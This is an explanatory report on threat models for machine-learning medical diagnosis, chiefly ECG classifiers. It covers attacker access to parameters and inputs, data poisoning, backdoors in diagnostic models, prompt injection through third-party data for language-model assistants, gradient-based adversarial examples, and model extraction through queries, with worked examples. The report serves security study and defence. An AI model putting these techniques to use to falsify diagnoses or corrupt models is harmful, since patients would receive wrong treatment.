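# Threat models for machine-learning medical diagnosis: access to the model's parameters and to its input data

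## What does a diagnostic system consist of, and what does a threat model specify?

Machine-learning diagnosis uses a computer model, fitted to past cases that clinicians have labelled, to identify a new patient's condition from medical data. The data may be an electrocardiogram (ECG, a trace of the heart's electrical activity), a series of glucose readings, a scan or a written note. Such models have spread partly because there is now more data than people can read; a wearable heart monitor can record for a month. Anyone who would profit from a wrong diagnosis has a reason to attack these models. A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, what they know, what they can change and what limits they work within. Engineers judge a system's security against a threat model because a system that withstands one attacker may fail against another who knows more or can reach a different part of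 it.

### One heartbeat, from chest to clinic

Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, found no single standard design for automated heart diagnosis, so they designed a reference system and then attacked it by feeding false signals into a live recording. In their design, a patient wears a small ECG device through the day, which sends its data to a central classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), and healthcare providers act on the result. Working systems now have a similar design. Rantula, Lipponen and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Neural Network for Interpreting Wearable Electrocardiogram Data in Atrial Fibrillation*, tested one on 116 patients in a Finnish emergency department, all of whom had atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, disturbed rhythms of the heart's upper chambers that raise the risk of stroke.

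The chain starts with the patient's actual state, which no part of the system observes directly. The electrode picks up a voltage at the skin, which depends on the heart but also on how well the electrode sits, whether the patient is moving and what mains wiring runs nearby. In *IoMT-SecAlarmBench*, a collection of bedside recordings with added attacks, Ugwuabonyi and Perkins (2026) write this relation, in slightly different notation, as x = g(S, η), where S is the patient's state, η is noise, g is the behaviour of the sensor and x is the measured signal. The signal can misrepresent the patient's condition even without an attacker. Sensor drift and patient movement contribute to false-alarm rates as high as 86% in intensive care, according to a figure Ugwuabonyi and Perkins cite.

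Electronics then amplify the voltage, and a converter turns it into a list of numbers. The chest strap that Rantula and colleagues used took 256 readings a second. Filters remove signals that are clearly not heartbeat. Ono and colleagues kept only frequencies between 0.5 and 50 Hz, which removes the slow drift caused by a badly placed electrode and most of the interference from mains power. Noise from movement lies at about 1 to 10 Hz, which the filter lets through, so it has to be handled at later stages.

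The numbers also pass from one machine to another. In the Finnish system, they went by Bluetooth to a phone, where an app collected them and sent them to a separate computer that ran the model. False data might enter through any of these machines. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) concludes that securing the device that contains the model is not enough, because an intruder can feed that device false data through another sensor or machine on the hospital network.

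Before the classifier can work, software has to cut the recording into pieces of the right form. The classifier in Ono and colleagues' experiment came from Kachuee, Fazeli and Sarrafzadeh (2018), in *ECG Heartbeat Classification*, who reduced the recordings to 125 readings a second and described the cutting step by step:

1. Take a ten-second window and rescale it so that its values run from zero to one.
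2. Find the local peaks and keep those above 0.9, which are mostly the tall spikes that mark each beat.
3. Take the median gap between spikes as the length of a beat, T.
4. From each spike, cut out a piece 1.2T long and add zeros until it reaches a fixed length.

For a heart beating 75 times a minute, T is 0.8 seconds, so the piece lasts 0.96 seconds and the beat becomes 120 numbers followed by zeros. Ono and colleagues found the beats with a different published method, but the result has the same form.

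The classifier turns those numbers into five probabilities, one for each class in an American industry standard. The classes are N (normal), S (a premature beat from the upper part of the heart), V (a beat that starts in the lower chambers), F (a fusion of N and V) and Q (paced or unclassifiable). Class N also includes beats with bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical pathways, so even a correct N does not mean the heart is healthy.

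A label on one beat is not yet a diagnosis. Rantula and colleagues' model classifies ten-second stretches, and further software discards any run of fibrillation or flutter shorter than 30 seconds, which removes an isolated stretch mislabeled as either rhythm. If the result is a diagnosis of fibrillation or flutter and the patient has other risk factors for stroke, doctors usually prescribe anticoagulants, drugs that reduce clotting.

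Diagnostic systems differ in how much of the data a human reviews. In the screening trial that *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)* describes, an algorithm read the recordings and technicians reviewed its candidate findings before a report went to the trial team, who did not read the traces again. Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography*, tested whether a model could replace the technicians, leaving a physician to confirm only the episodes it picks out. On 14,606 recordings, averaging 14 days each, the model missed a critical arrhythmia (a dangerous disturbance of rhythm) in 3.2 patients per thousand, against 44.3 for technicians, but it raised more false alarms. This is a strong argument for the change when nobody has tampered with the recordings. However, the physician can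 correct only the model's false alarms, because nobody reviews the stretches it did not flag.

### Training, deployment and the parameters

A model of this kind is a formula with a very large number of adjustable constants, called parameters. Here θ denotes the parameters, x the measured signal in the form that reaches the model, and f_θ(x) the output. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) uses nearly the same notation to distinguish training from deployment. In training, an algorithm uses examples with correct labels y and adjusts θ to reduce the average gap between f_θ(x) and y. In deployment, θ stays fixed and the model computes f_θ(x) for new patients. Some systems keep adjusting θ during use, so their inputs have a lasting effect. Kachuee and colleagues trained a model on recordings from 47 people, with every beat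 labelled by at least two cardiologists, and it classified 93.4% of 4,079 held-out beats correctly.

In the Finnish study, θ stayed fixed even though the input changed. The researchers had trained their network on 15,816 recordings with several leads (simultaneous electrical views of the heart), and it took three leads as input. The chest strap supplied only one, so they copied its trace into all three channels instead of retraining. The model recognised 96.2% of the hours of fibrillation but only 55.8% of the hours of flutter. The missed hours were ordinary errors that involved no attacker, and a threat model deals with the additional errors that somebody causes on purpose.

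### The parts of a threat model

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide a threat model into assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that a claim of security cannot be tested fairly without one. Either no experiment could contradict the claim, or a trivial one would, because an attacker without limits can always rewrite the model or replace the entire input. A threat model therefore needs to limit the attacker's capabilities. Research on images usually limits the size of the change by requiring D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D is the distance between the original input x and the altered input x′, and ε is a small number. For a heartbeat trace scaled from zero to one, an ε of 0.02 on each reading would mean that no point moves by more than 2% of the full scale.

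Medical threat models also tend to require that the attacker's false data be plausible. In *DSTAN-Med* (Ugwuabonyi and Perkins, 2026), a study of detecting false data from medical devices, the attacker knows the normal range of each vital sign from published clinical references and keeps every false value within it. The attacker does not control the patient's physiology, the detector that looks for tampering, the detector's training data or the labels.

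Ono and colleagues sketch several people who might attack an ECG system. Two of them, a patient who wants to hide an arrhythmia and a member of hospital staff who wants to invent one, fill in the parts like this:

| | Patient hiding an arrhythmia | Insider inventing an arrhythmia |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A normal result, to avoid paying for procedures or drugs | An abnormal result, to charge for unnecessary procedures |
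| Knowledge | Public ECG datasets; not the parameters | Possibly the parameters, and how the clinic records and prepares the signal |
| Capability | Handles the device while wearing it | Handles the device before the patient gets it and during maintenance |
| Constraints | Limited scope to tamper; must hide every episode | The false episode must survive filtering, beat-cutting and any human review |

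Attackers' goals are ordinary ones, such as financial gain. In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) argue that health care provides this motive because its parties have competing interests and billions of dollars depend on the systems' outputs. Carlini and colleagues doubt that many people could profit from fooling a self-driving car, although researchers often study that threat.

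The knowledge row is less certain. Ono and colleagues assumed that clinics will keep parameters from the public and that some staff will be able to see them, but they acknowledged that nobody yet knew how clinics would handle this. Carlini and colleagues advise designers to follow Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. Researchers in medicine have recently often assumed a less informed attacker. In *ROAST* (2026), a study of defences for models that read glucose and heart rate, the attacker does not know that an anomaly detector is checking the data. Carlini and colleagues call success against such an attacker a bare minimum, so it is little evidence that a defence would stop an attacker who knows about the detector.

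The patient's constraint is that every episode of the arrhythmia must be hidden. Johnson and colleagues counted an arrhythmia as missed only if no episode in the whole recording was reported, so by that standard one reported episode in two weeks defeats the concealment. The insider needs only one convincing episode, perhaps 30 seconds long, but a physician may then look at it. Ono and colleagues conceded that a specialist who saw their altered traces would probably grow suspicious. They saw this as another reason to think hospital staff are the most likely attackers, since the person who reviews the traces may be the one who arranged the fraud.

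### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

Computer security divides harms into three kinds, which Papernot and colleagues apply to machine learning. An attack on confidentiality exposes the model or the data behind it, such as patients' records. An attack on availability keeps people from getting useful outputs when they need them. An attack on integrity makes the system produce outputs the attacker chooses. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, uses the same scheme but replaces "confidentiality" with "privacy", the usual term in the field. The hidden arrhythmia and the invented one are both wrong diagnoses, so they are failures of integrity, which this report focuses on from here on.

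Some of the literature uses these terms differently. *Secure and Robust Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Qayyum, Qadir and colleagues, 2020) uses "integrity" only for attacks that increase missed cases, and "availability" for attacks that increase false alarms. Under those definitions, the patient and the insider would fall into separate categories, though both want the system to give a false answer.

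Device regulation uses "integrity" in another sense. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) names five security objectives, which the trade magazine 24x7 lists as authenticity (including integrity), authorisation, availability, confidentiality, and secure and timely updating. Pairing integrity with authenticity suggests the word's older meaning, that the data and code are genuine and unaltered, rather than that the prediction is correct. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) points out that people expect a model to be correct even on inputs whose integrity nobody has verified. The 120 numbers that represent a heartbeat, for instance, don't show which patient they came from.

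### Read access and write access

Read access is the ability to learn something without changing it, and write access is the ability to change it. An employee who can copy the file that holds θ has read access to the parameters. She can work out at home what the model would return for any x, but this doesn't change the model in the clinic. If she can replace the file, she has write access, and every later patient gets the altered model. Similarly, someone who can watch a patient's readings has read access to the signal, and someone who can alter them has write access. Read access still matters to an attacker who can change something else, and NIST notes that it may be crucial for mounting stronger attacks.

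Read access and write access don't imply each other, so a threat model has to state both for each item. A patient who shifts an electrode changes the signal without seeing the trace. The attacker in *ROAST* can write to the path between the sensor and the app. The attacker can also read the other readings on the patient's phone, including those the patient typed in, which helps to keep the false values consistent with the rest. In Ono and colleagues' scenarios, both the patient and the insider can write to the signal because they handle the device. Only the insider might be able to read θ, and neither needs to change it.

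## How do threat models divide attackers by access?

### Influencing training or probing the result

An early scheme divides attackers by whether they can influence how a model learns. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) illustrates it with a program that learns to tell network intrusions from normal traffic. A causative attack alters training through influence over the training data, as when someone slips mislabelled heartbeats into a heart clinic's training set. In an exploratory attack, the attacker leaves training alone and tries to discover information about the model, either by sending it inputs and watching the response or by analysing it offline. For example, an attacker might send test recordings to the clinic's finished classifier until it misses an arrhythmia.

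Barreno and colleagues combined this division with two others. An attack can target one particular input or any input that will serve, with a continuous range in between. It can also violate integrity or availability. They defined an integrity violation as getting an intrusion classified as normal, and an availability violation as causing so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes useless. These definitions suit network security better than medicine, since a hospital insider who causes a single false diagnosis of arrhythmia would commit neither violation.

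Distinguishing causative from exploratory attacks helps a defender because the two call for different remedies. Against causative attacks, Barreno and colleagues proposed regularisation, which penalises complicated models so that a few bad examples can do less to distort what the model learns. Against exploratory attacks, they proposed hiding information, although they called their defences speculative and were unsure how much secrecy would achieve. The value of secrecy depends on what the attacker already knows. An attacker who doesn't know what kind of boundary the model draws between its classes might need a number of probes proportional to the size of the input space, which is enormous for a heartbeat of 120 numbers. But a few well-chosen probes might be enough for one who knows the learning algorithm, as Barreno and colleagues assumed attackers do.

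Some attackers don't fit this scheme well. An employee who replaces the parameter file after training has not touched the training data, so the attack isn't causative, but it is hardly exploratory either. The exploratory class also groups together two separate abilities, finding an input that the model gets wrong and getting that input into the system. A rival company might be able to find such an input, and a patient might be able to submit it.

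### NIST's six capabilities

The taxonomy that NIST published in 2025 lists these powers separately. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, give six capabilities for attackers of predictive models, which classify or score cases rather than generate text:

- Training data control: the attacker inserts or changes some of the examples from which the model learns.
- Model control: the attacker changes the parameters. One route is federated learning, in which several institutions train a model together by sending updates to a central server, and a dishonest member can send false ones.
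- Testing data control: the attacker changes the inputs that reach the model after training. In a clinic, "testing data" therefore includes the measured signals of real patients.
- Source code control: the attacker changes the machine-learning software, including any libraries it borrows from third parties.
- Query access: the attacker submits inputs and receives the model's labels or confidence scores.
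- Label limit: the attacker cannot choose the labels on the training examples they supply.

Four of these give the attacker write access, while query access gives read access. The label limit, which stops the attacker from choosing an example's label, is realistic in medicine. Cardiologists labelled the beats that Kachuee and colleagues used, so a patient whose doctored recording ended up in such a collection would have controlled the recording but not its label.

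An attacker with query access can submit inputs to a model without having write access to patients' data. For example, a test recording uploaded to a vendor's service does not enter any patient's file. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) treats the two kinds of access as one step, because the attacker it describes delivers the altered input by querying the model. That is reasonable for a malware scanner that accepts files from anyone. In a hospital, one person may be able to try out inputs and another to alter a patient's ECG, so a medical threat model has to specify each kind of access separately.

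Other researchers divide access to training data into finer categories. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021) distinguishes between read access, write access and no access. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) divides write access into adding new examples and modifying existing ones. This distinction also applies in medicine, where a patient who donates a recording can only add to a dataset, while a database administrator may be able to change what other people contributed.

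### What the attacker knows

Vassilev and colleagues treat knowledge as a separate dimension, with three broad levels. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's architecture (the form of the formula that uses the parameters). A black-box attacker knows very little about the system but may be able to query it. A grey-box attacker falls anywhere in between, and might know the architecture but not the parameters, or might have data that resembles the training data and know how the system prepares its inputs. Vassilev and colleagues single out health care as a field where knowing how inputs are prepared matters. For the ECG classifier, that knowledge would include the rule for cutting a recording into beats.

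Definitions of white-box differ on whether the attacker knows the training data. *LatAtk*, a study of attacks on medical images, includes the training data in what the attacker knows. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* includes it only "occasionally", and *The Threat of Adversarial Attack on a COVID-19 CT Image-Based Deep Learning System* mentions only knowledge of the model, such as its structure and parameters. Under NIST's definition, someone who has every parameter but has never seen the training data is a grey-box attacker. All four definitions describe what the attacker can see, and none requires the ability to change the model.

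Read access can strengthen an attack, as NIST notes, because it helps the attacker decide what to change elsewhere. An insider who can alter an ECG and has copied the model's parameters can calculate which small alteration would move the classifier's output furthest. Without the parameters, the insider would have to estimate this from the outputs or practise on a surrogate model.

The catalogue of attacks that Bitton and colleagues compiled shows the same pattern. They describe five kinds of attack that use adversarial examples. In all five, the attacker changes only the input, but what the attacker draws on varies:

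- full knowledge of the system
- the model's scores
- its final decisions alone
- a dataset similar to the training data
- the training data itself

The catalogue also contains eight kinds of data poisoning. Four require perfect knowledge of the system, while the other four need only a surrogate model. Knowledge makes an attack easier to design, but all eight still require the ability to write to the training data.

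Vassilev and colleagues justify the strong assumptions of white-box attacks mainly as a way to test a system against the worst case. They describe black-box attacks as the most practical because these use only the interfaces available to ordinary users. A defence that withstands a white-box attack has therefore passed a hard test, but a successful white-box attack is weak evidence that anyone outside the developer's organisation could repeat it.

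### Explanations and third-party data

*SoK: The Anatomy of Healthcare AI Security and Privacy Research* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adapts this scheme to medicine, based on a review of 109 studies of attacks and defences. It keeps training data control, model control, testing data control and query access. It treats the label limit as part of training data control, leaves out source code control and adds two new capabilities.

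One kind of access is access to explanations. Some medical software explains its output, for example with a map of the parts of a scan that most influenced the result. Doctors want these explanations so they can judge whether to trust the result, but Chang and colleagues warn that an attacker can use them to strengthen other attacks or can attack the explanations themselves.

Explanations also complicate the scale from black-box to white-box. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026) discusses systems that return gradients, which measure how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each part of the input. A gradient can reveal far more than a label, even though the parameters stay hidden. The review argues that "black-box" understates what such an attacker learns, while "white-box" wrongly implies that they have seen the parameters. It therefore records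 what the attacker knows about the model separately from what the deployed system returns, along with the attacker's goal, other data and number of queries. The review covers attacks on privacy, but the distinction applies equally to attackers who want to cause a wrong diagnosis.

The other addition is injection through third-party data. Some medical assistants built on language models look up web pages, documents or databases. An attacker who can edit one of those sources can plant instructions that the assistant may follow. This attacker needs no access to the patient's data or to the model. NIST's separate list for generative models has an equivalent, called resource control, so the capability is new only to the list for predictive models. It matters for systems that fetch outside text, but not for a classifier that receives only 120 numbers.

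### Reading set against writing

The table below groups attackers by what they can read of the model and what they can change. Each filled cell gives one medical example, marked as either an experiment or a scenario that nobody is known to have carried out in that form.

| The attacker can change | Reads nothing | Reads outputs | Reads part of the model | Reads all parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
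| The signal | A patient gives false information about their health to get a negative result (scenario) | A program alters images of heart arteries, guided by the target model's performance (experiment) | Changes too small for a clinician to notice mislead a medical model (experiment) | An insider who has copied the parameters invents an arrhythmia (scenario) |
| The training data | Someone corrupts training images so that a model calls a malignant case benign (scenario) | A clinician who sees the model's diagnoses falsifies records that will go into its next training set (scenario) | Researchers corrupt health records with partial knowledge of the model (experiment) | Researchers corrupt health records with full knowledge of the model (experiment) |
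| The model | | A customer corrupts a medical language model through the vendor's retraining service (scenario) | | A researcher releases a diagnostic model with a backdoor in it (scenario) |

The top row draws on several kinds of evidence. Chang and colleagues describe patients who falsify what they report, for instance to avoid the stigma of a condition. The images of heart arteries come from *Exploring lightweight knowledge distillation with adversarial attack for efficient coronary artery vessel segmentation*, where researchers built the attacker to help train a better model. That model traces blood vessels, which is only a step towards a diagnosis. For partial knowledge, *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) reports that work from 2019 showed effective attacks by someone who knew only part of the model and the general distribution of its data.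 The insider comes from Ono and colleagues' scenarios.

The malignant case in the middle row comes from *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (2025), which stresses that the attacker needs access to the training data but not to the deployed system. The two experiments on health records come from a single study cited by Vassilev and colleagues. They were designed to degrade a model's predictions in general, so they do not show that an attacker could choose one patient's diagnosis. The clinician example is an illustration. *FRAME* (2025), a risk-assessment method, lists poisoning attacks in which the attacker sees only the model's scores or decisions during training, but does not link them to medicine.

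The bottom row of the table has two gaps. An intruder could overwrite a clinic's parameter file without reading it, but filling it with random numbers would probably break the model rather than make it give a chosen wrong diagnosis. An intruder who knew the architecture could install a working model of the same form, but would then know all the parameters of the model in use. The retraining service is an exception, because its customers can change parameters without seeing them. Vassilev and colleagues count public fine-tuning services, which let customers train a vendor's model further on their own examples, as a form of model control. The medical version in the table is hypothetical.

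Researchers have concentrated on the top row. About 39% of the studies Chang and colleagues reviewed dealt with adversarial examples. Sources disagree about how much these attackers usually know. The study of COVID-19 scans states that most current attack algorithms are white-box, whereas Chang and colleagues describe black-box and grey-box settings as typical. This may be partly because the study of scans was describing attack algorithms in general, most of which were developed outside medicine.

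### White-box access is not control of the model

White-box knowledge corresponds roughly to the table's right-hand column, and control of the model corresponds to the bottom row. They overlap in only one cell, but people often treat them as the same thing. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) defines a white-box attacker as one who can access the model's weights, architecture and training information, then gives backdoors in the weights as an example of a white-box attack. Backdoors fit that definition only if "access" includes permission to make changes.

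Much of this confusion comes from the word "access", which can mean reading or writing. Bitton and colleagues list eleven kinds of access separately from the attacker's knowledge, which is clearer than most schemes. But in their entry for access to training data, "access" means writing the data when they describe poisoning and reading it when they describe theft. Chang and colleagues asked healthcare workers in a survey who might have "direct access to AI model parameters", which a respondent could take to mean reading the parameters or changing them.

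A formal definition can remove ambiguity about what an attacker may do. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) describes security as a game between an attacker and an AI system, with separate switches that let the attacker see the model, insert data during training and insert data during use. A white-box attack turns on the switch for seeing the model. The data switches determine whether the attacker can also corrupt the training data or the inputs.

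Read access to a model's parameters is easy to confuse with write access, because anyone who downloads a model with published parameters can both read and edit them. But the edits affect only the downloaded copy. A clinic that runs the original is unaffected unless somebody persuades it to install the altered version.

The distinction also matters for protection. A clinic that locks its parameter file against changes prevents one form of tampering, but a leaked copy would still help someone who can alter signals. Keeping the parameters secret does not stop an intruder from replacing the file, or protect a hospital that installs a model somebody has already corrupted. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) describes how an attacker could plant a backdoor in a clinical system "without ever touching hospital infrastructure" by putting an altered parameter file in a public repository.

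### Attacks that cross the rows

To compare the three rows in symbols, let D be the set of training examples and T the training algorithm, so that θ = T(D). A prime marks anything the attacker has caused to change.

| Attack | What the clinic computes | How the change comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Input manipulation | f_θ(x′) | The attacker changes the signal |
| Data poisoning | f_θ′(x), where θ′ = T(D′) | The attacker changes the examples, and training then changes the parameters |
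| Model tampering | f_θ′(x) | The attacker changes the parameters directly |
| Backdoor | f_θ′(x′) | The attacker changes the model by either route, and the signal contains the trigger |

Data poisoning and model tampering require different access, though some writers group them together because both alter the model's parameters. A poisoner chooses some of the examples in D′ but does not choose θ′, because the training algorithm computes it from all the examples, including those the poisoner did not choose. Poisoning also has no effect until the developer trains a model on the corrupted data, so it does not change a model whose parameters are already fixed.

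If somebody replaces the parameter file in a clinic, the clinic can detect the change by comparing its file with the one the developer released. This check would not detect poisoning, because the developer would have unknowingly released the poisoned parameters and the two files would match.

Some systems, which Barreno and colleagues call online learners, keep training during use, so their input signal also serves as training data. An attacker can shift the parameters of such a system by altering the signal, and gradual changes may be hard to detect. Vassilev and colleagues describe an example from industrial plants, where operators often retrain attack detectors on recent sensor data to keep up with slow changes in the equipment. An attacker can imitate a faulty sensor during that period so that the detector learns to accept the pattern, and a later attack then goes unnoticed. A heart monitor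 that adapted to each wearer might be vulnerable to the same approach.

Taxonomies disagree about how to classify attacks on online learners, which keep training during use. The 2020 survey of attacks in cyber security assigns them to the period of use, on the ground that poisoning is usually a by-product rather than the attacker's main aim. Barreno and colleagues sort attacks by their influence on training, which would make at least the deliberate cases causative. For a threat model of a medical device, stating whether the device learns from its patients matters more than the label. If it does, write access to the signal must also count as write access to the parameters.

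A backdoor attacker needs one kind of write access to make the model learn the hidden behaviour and another, later, to get the trigger into an input. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the testing data. Vassilev and colleagues also describe backdoors planted through the source code or the parameters, but the attacker still has to deliver the trigger when the model is in use.

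This requirement limits the attacker with the public repository, who can plant the backdoor without any contact with the hospital but needs some influence over a chosen patient's data to use it against that patient. The attacker might alter the recording, have an accomplice do it or choose a trigger that the patient can carry into the examination. Researchers have used sunglasses and earrings as triggers for face recognition. An attacker who can do none of these things cannot reliably activate the backdoor.

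## What does an attacker gain by reading the model's parameters?

An attacker who can alter a patient's signal can use the model's parameters to calculate the most damaging change instead of estimating it. A heartbeat recorded as 120 numbers can be altered in many ways, and most small changes don't affect the diagnosis. The attacker's gain depends on how accurate the estimate would be without the parameters.

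### From parameters to gradient

The attack uses almost the same calculation as training. To reduce a model's error, measured by a loss function L(f_θ(x), y), a training algorithm calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. The attacker holds the parameters fixed and calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each number in the input x. These values make up the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL. A positive value means that raising that number slightly makes the model's answer worse, and a negative value means that lowering it does.

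A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for finding gradients, starts from the loss and works back one layer at a time, multiplying by each layer's rate of change until it reaches the input. Those rates depend on the parameters θ and the architecture, so the attacker needs both.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned the gradient into a one-step attack called the fast gradient sign method:

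x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f_θ(x), y))

The sign function reduces each entry of the gradient to +1 or −1, so every input moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss. If the limit applies to each input separately and the loss is linear over that distance, no other change within the limit raises the loss more. Inputs that barely affect the loss move as far as those that affect it a great deal, because moving one input doesn't reduce how far the others can move.

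In a deep network, the gradient itself changes as the input moves. Projected gradient descent, the method that researchers usually trace to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), therefore takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

x⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ = clip( x⁽ⁱ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f_θ(x⁽ⁱ⁾), y)) )

Here α is the step size, and "clip" is the projection, which brings any number that is more than ε from its original value back within that limit. Defenders use the same search, because training a model on the altered inputs the search finds makes the model harder to fool.

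Both formulas contain the patient's recording x as well as the parameters θ, so an attacker who has the parameters but has never seen the recording cannot calculate the best change to it. The attacker has to look for a change that works on most recordings.

### An example with three inputs

Suppose a model has three inputs, computes the score w·x + b and diagnoses disease when the score is above zero. Its weights are w = (2, −1, 0.5), and b = −0.4. For a patient with x = (0.3, 0.4, 0.2), the score is 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.1, so the model classifies the patient as healthy.

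An attacker who wants a false diagnosis of disease may change each input by 0.05. The gradient of a model like this one points along its weights, so an attacker who has read w knows to raise the first and third inputs and lower the second. The altered input is (0.35, 0.35, 0.25), and its score is 0.7 − 0.35 + 0.125 − 0.4 = +0.075, so the model now diagnoses disease. The score has risen by 0.175, which is 0.05 times the sum of the weights' absolute values and the largest shift that any permitted change could produce.

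Without the weights, the attacker has to guess whether to raise or lower each input. There are eight combinations:

| First input | Second input | Third input | New score | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up | down | up | +0.075 | diseased |
| up | down | down | +0.025 | diseased |
| up | up | up | −0.025 | healthy |
| up | up | down | −0.075 | healthy |
| down | down | up | −0.125 | healthy |
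| down | down | down | −0.175 | healthy |
| down | up | up | −0.225 | healthy |
| down | up | down | −0.275 | healthy |

Only two of the eight succeed, so a blind guess works one time in four. (An intruder who could write to the model would not need any of this, because raising b by slightly more than 0.1 would also turn this patient's result.)

### Why the advantage grows with the number of inputs

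With only three inputs, a blind attacker's guess has one chance in four of working, so the parameters are useful but not essential. They matter far more when there are many inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that if a model has n inputs and its weights have an average size of m, an informed attacker who changes each input by ε moves the score by εmn, because every change pushes the score the same way. A blind attacker's changes mostly cancel out. Their expected effect is zero, and if the weights are all the same size, their typical effect is only εm√n. The informed attacker's effect is then √n times larger, or about 11 times for a heartbeat of 120 numbers and about 388 times for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels (150,528 numbers).

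Suppose a heartbeat model has 120 weights of size 1, a patient's score is −1, and each input value can change by at most 0.02. An attacker who has read the weights can raise the score by 2.4, more than enough to take it past zero. A blind guess typically moves the score by about 0.22, and fewer than one guess in 100,000 would take it past zero.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on a simple linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they changed each pixel's value by a quarter of its range, which still left the digits readable. They argued that deep networks are also vulnerable because they behave almost linearly near any given input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found it false. The networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The √n rule is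 therefore exact only for linear models and is a rough guide for deep networks. The attack still works on deep networks, though. A deeper network that Goodfellow and colleagues tested misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits.

### What replaces the parameters when they are hidden

An attacker who cannot read the parameters can use query access, training data or both, according to *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2021), a study of defences for image classifiers.

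Queries are most useful when the model returns its scores. In the three-input example, the attacker needs one query for the original input and three more, each raising a different input by 0.05. The original score is −0.1, and the other three are 0, −0.15 and −0.075. Dividing each change in score by 0.05 gives the weights, 2, −1 and 0.5, and subtracting the weighted inputs from the original score gives b. The attacker then has every parameter without having seen the file. Copying a model through its answers is called model extraction, and it takes n + 1 queries for a linear model with n inputs. A deep network's scores don't depend on its parameters in such a simple way, so attackers usually only estimate the gradient or build an imitation that gives similar answers.

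If the model returns only a diagnosis, the attacker can search for the point at which the diagnosis changes. In the example, it changes when the first input rises by 0.05, the second falls by 0.1 or the third rises by 0.2. A shorter distance means a larger weight, so the weights must be in the ratio 4 : −2 : 1. The attacker doesn't learn their true size, but the sign method needs only the signs. Searching for each distance separately takes more queries. Small random changes to the input may also disrupt the search, which is why Mahmood and colleagues didn't test attacks that rely on queries alone.

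With training data, the attacker can build a surrogate model, use its gradient to alter an input, and send that input to the real model. This works only if the attack transfers, meaning that an input that causes an error in the surrogate also causes one in the real model. Attacks often transfer because models trained on the same task tend to have similar decision boundaries.

The two methods can also be combined. The attacker submits inputs to the target model, records its answers and trains the surrogate to reproduce them instead of the true labels. This is a looser form of model extraction. *When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on medical models that read both images and text, cites a 2025 attack that replicated such a model using everyday pictures instead of medical ones.

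Surrogates also help attackers get past some defences that make the model's gradient so erratic or flat that a white-box attack fails, because a surrogate has a usable gradient of its own. Mahmood and colleagues tested nine defences on small pictures of animals, vehicles and clothing, and seven improved security by less than 25% against attackers who used surrogates. A white-box test is therefore not always the worst case, even though the white-box attacker knows more.

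### Three medical classifiers in 2018

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues ran the same attack on medical images with and without the parameters. They built three classifiers, one each for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, collapsed lung in chest X-rays and melanoma in close-up photographs of moles. Each began as ResNet-50, a standard network that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Finlayson's team then trained each one further on medical images, which is known as fine-tuning.

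They used 20 steps of projected gradient descent with ε = 0.02, and the changes were invisible to the eye. For the white-box attack, they took the gradient from the classifier itself. For the black-box attack, they took it from a surrogate that they had trained independently with the same architecture. The classifiers' accuracy was as follows:

| | Retina | Chest X-ray | Moles |
|---|---|---|---|
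| Unaltered images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Attack using the parameters | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack using a surrogate | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |

With access to the parameters, the attack produced a wrong diagnosis for every image. An attack using a surrogate model did just as well on retinal photographs, so keeping the parameters secret would have protected almost nobody. On moles, secrecy would have protected more than a third of the diagnoses. However, the surrogate was unusually good because it had the target's architecture and, as later researchers pointed out, the same training data. An outsider without these advantages would probably do worse, and under NIST's scheme this would count as a grey-box attack.

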